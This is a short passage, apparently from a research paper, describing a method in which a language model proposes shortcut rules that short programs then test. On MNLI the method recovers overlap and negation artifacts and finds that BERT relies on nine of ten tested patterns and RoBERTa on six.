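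On MNLI, this process rediscovered the overlap and negation artifacts. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. A developer can read each rule and reject any that reflects real inference, which isn't possible with TinyBERT's probabilities. This approach can find only shortcuts that the language model proposes and that a short program can detect.
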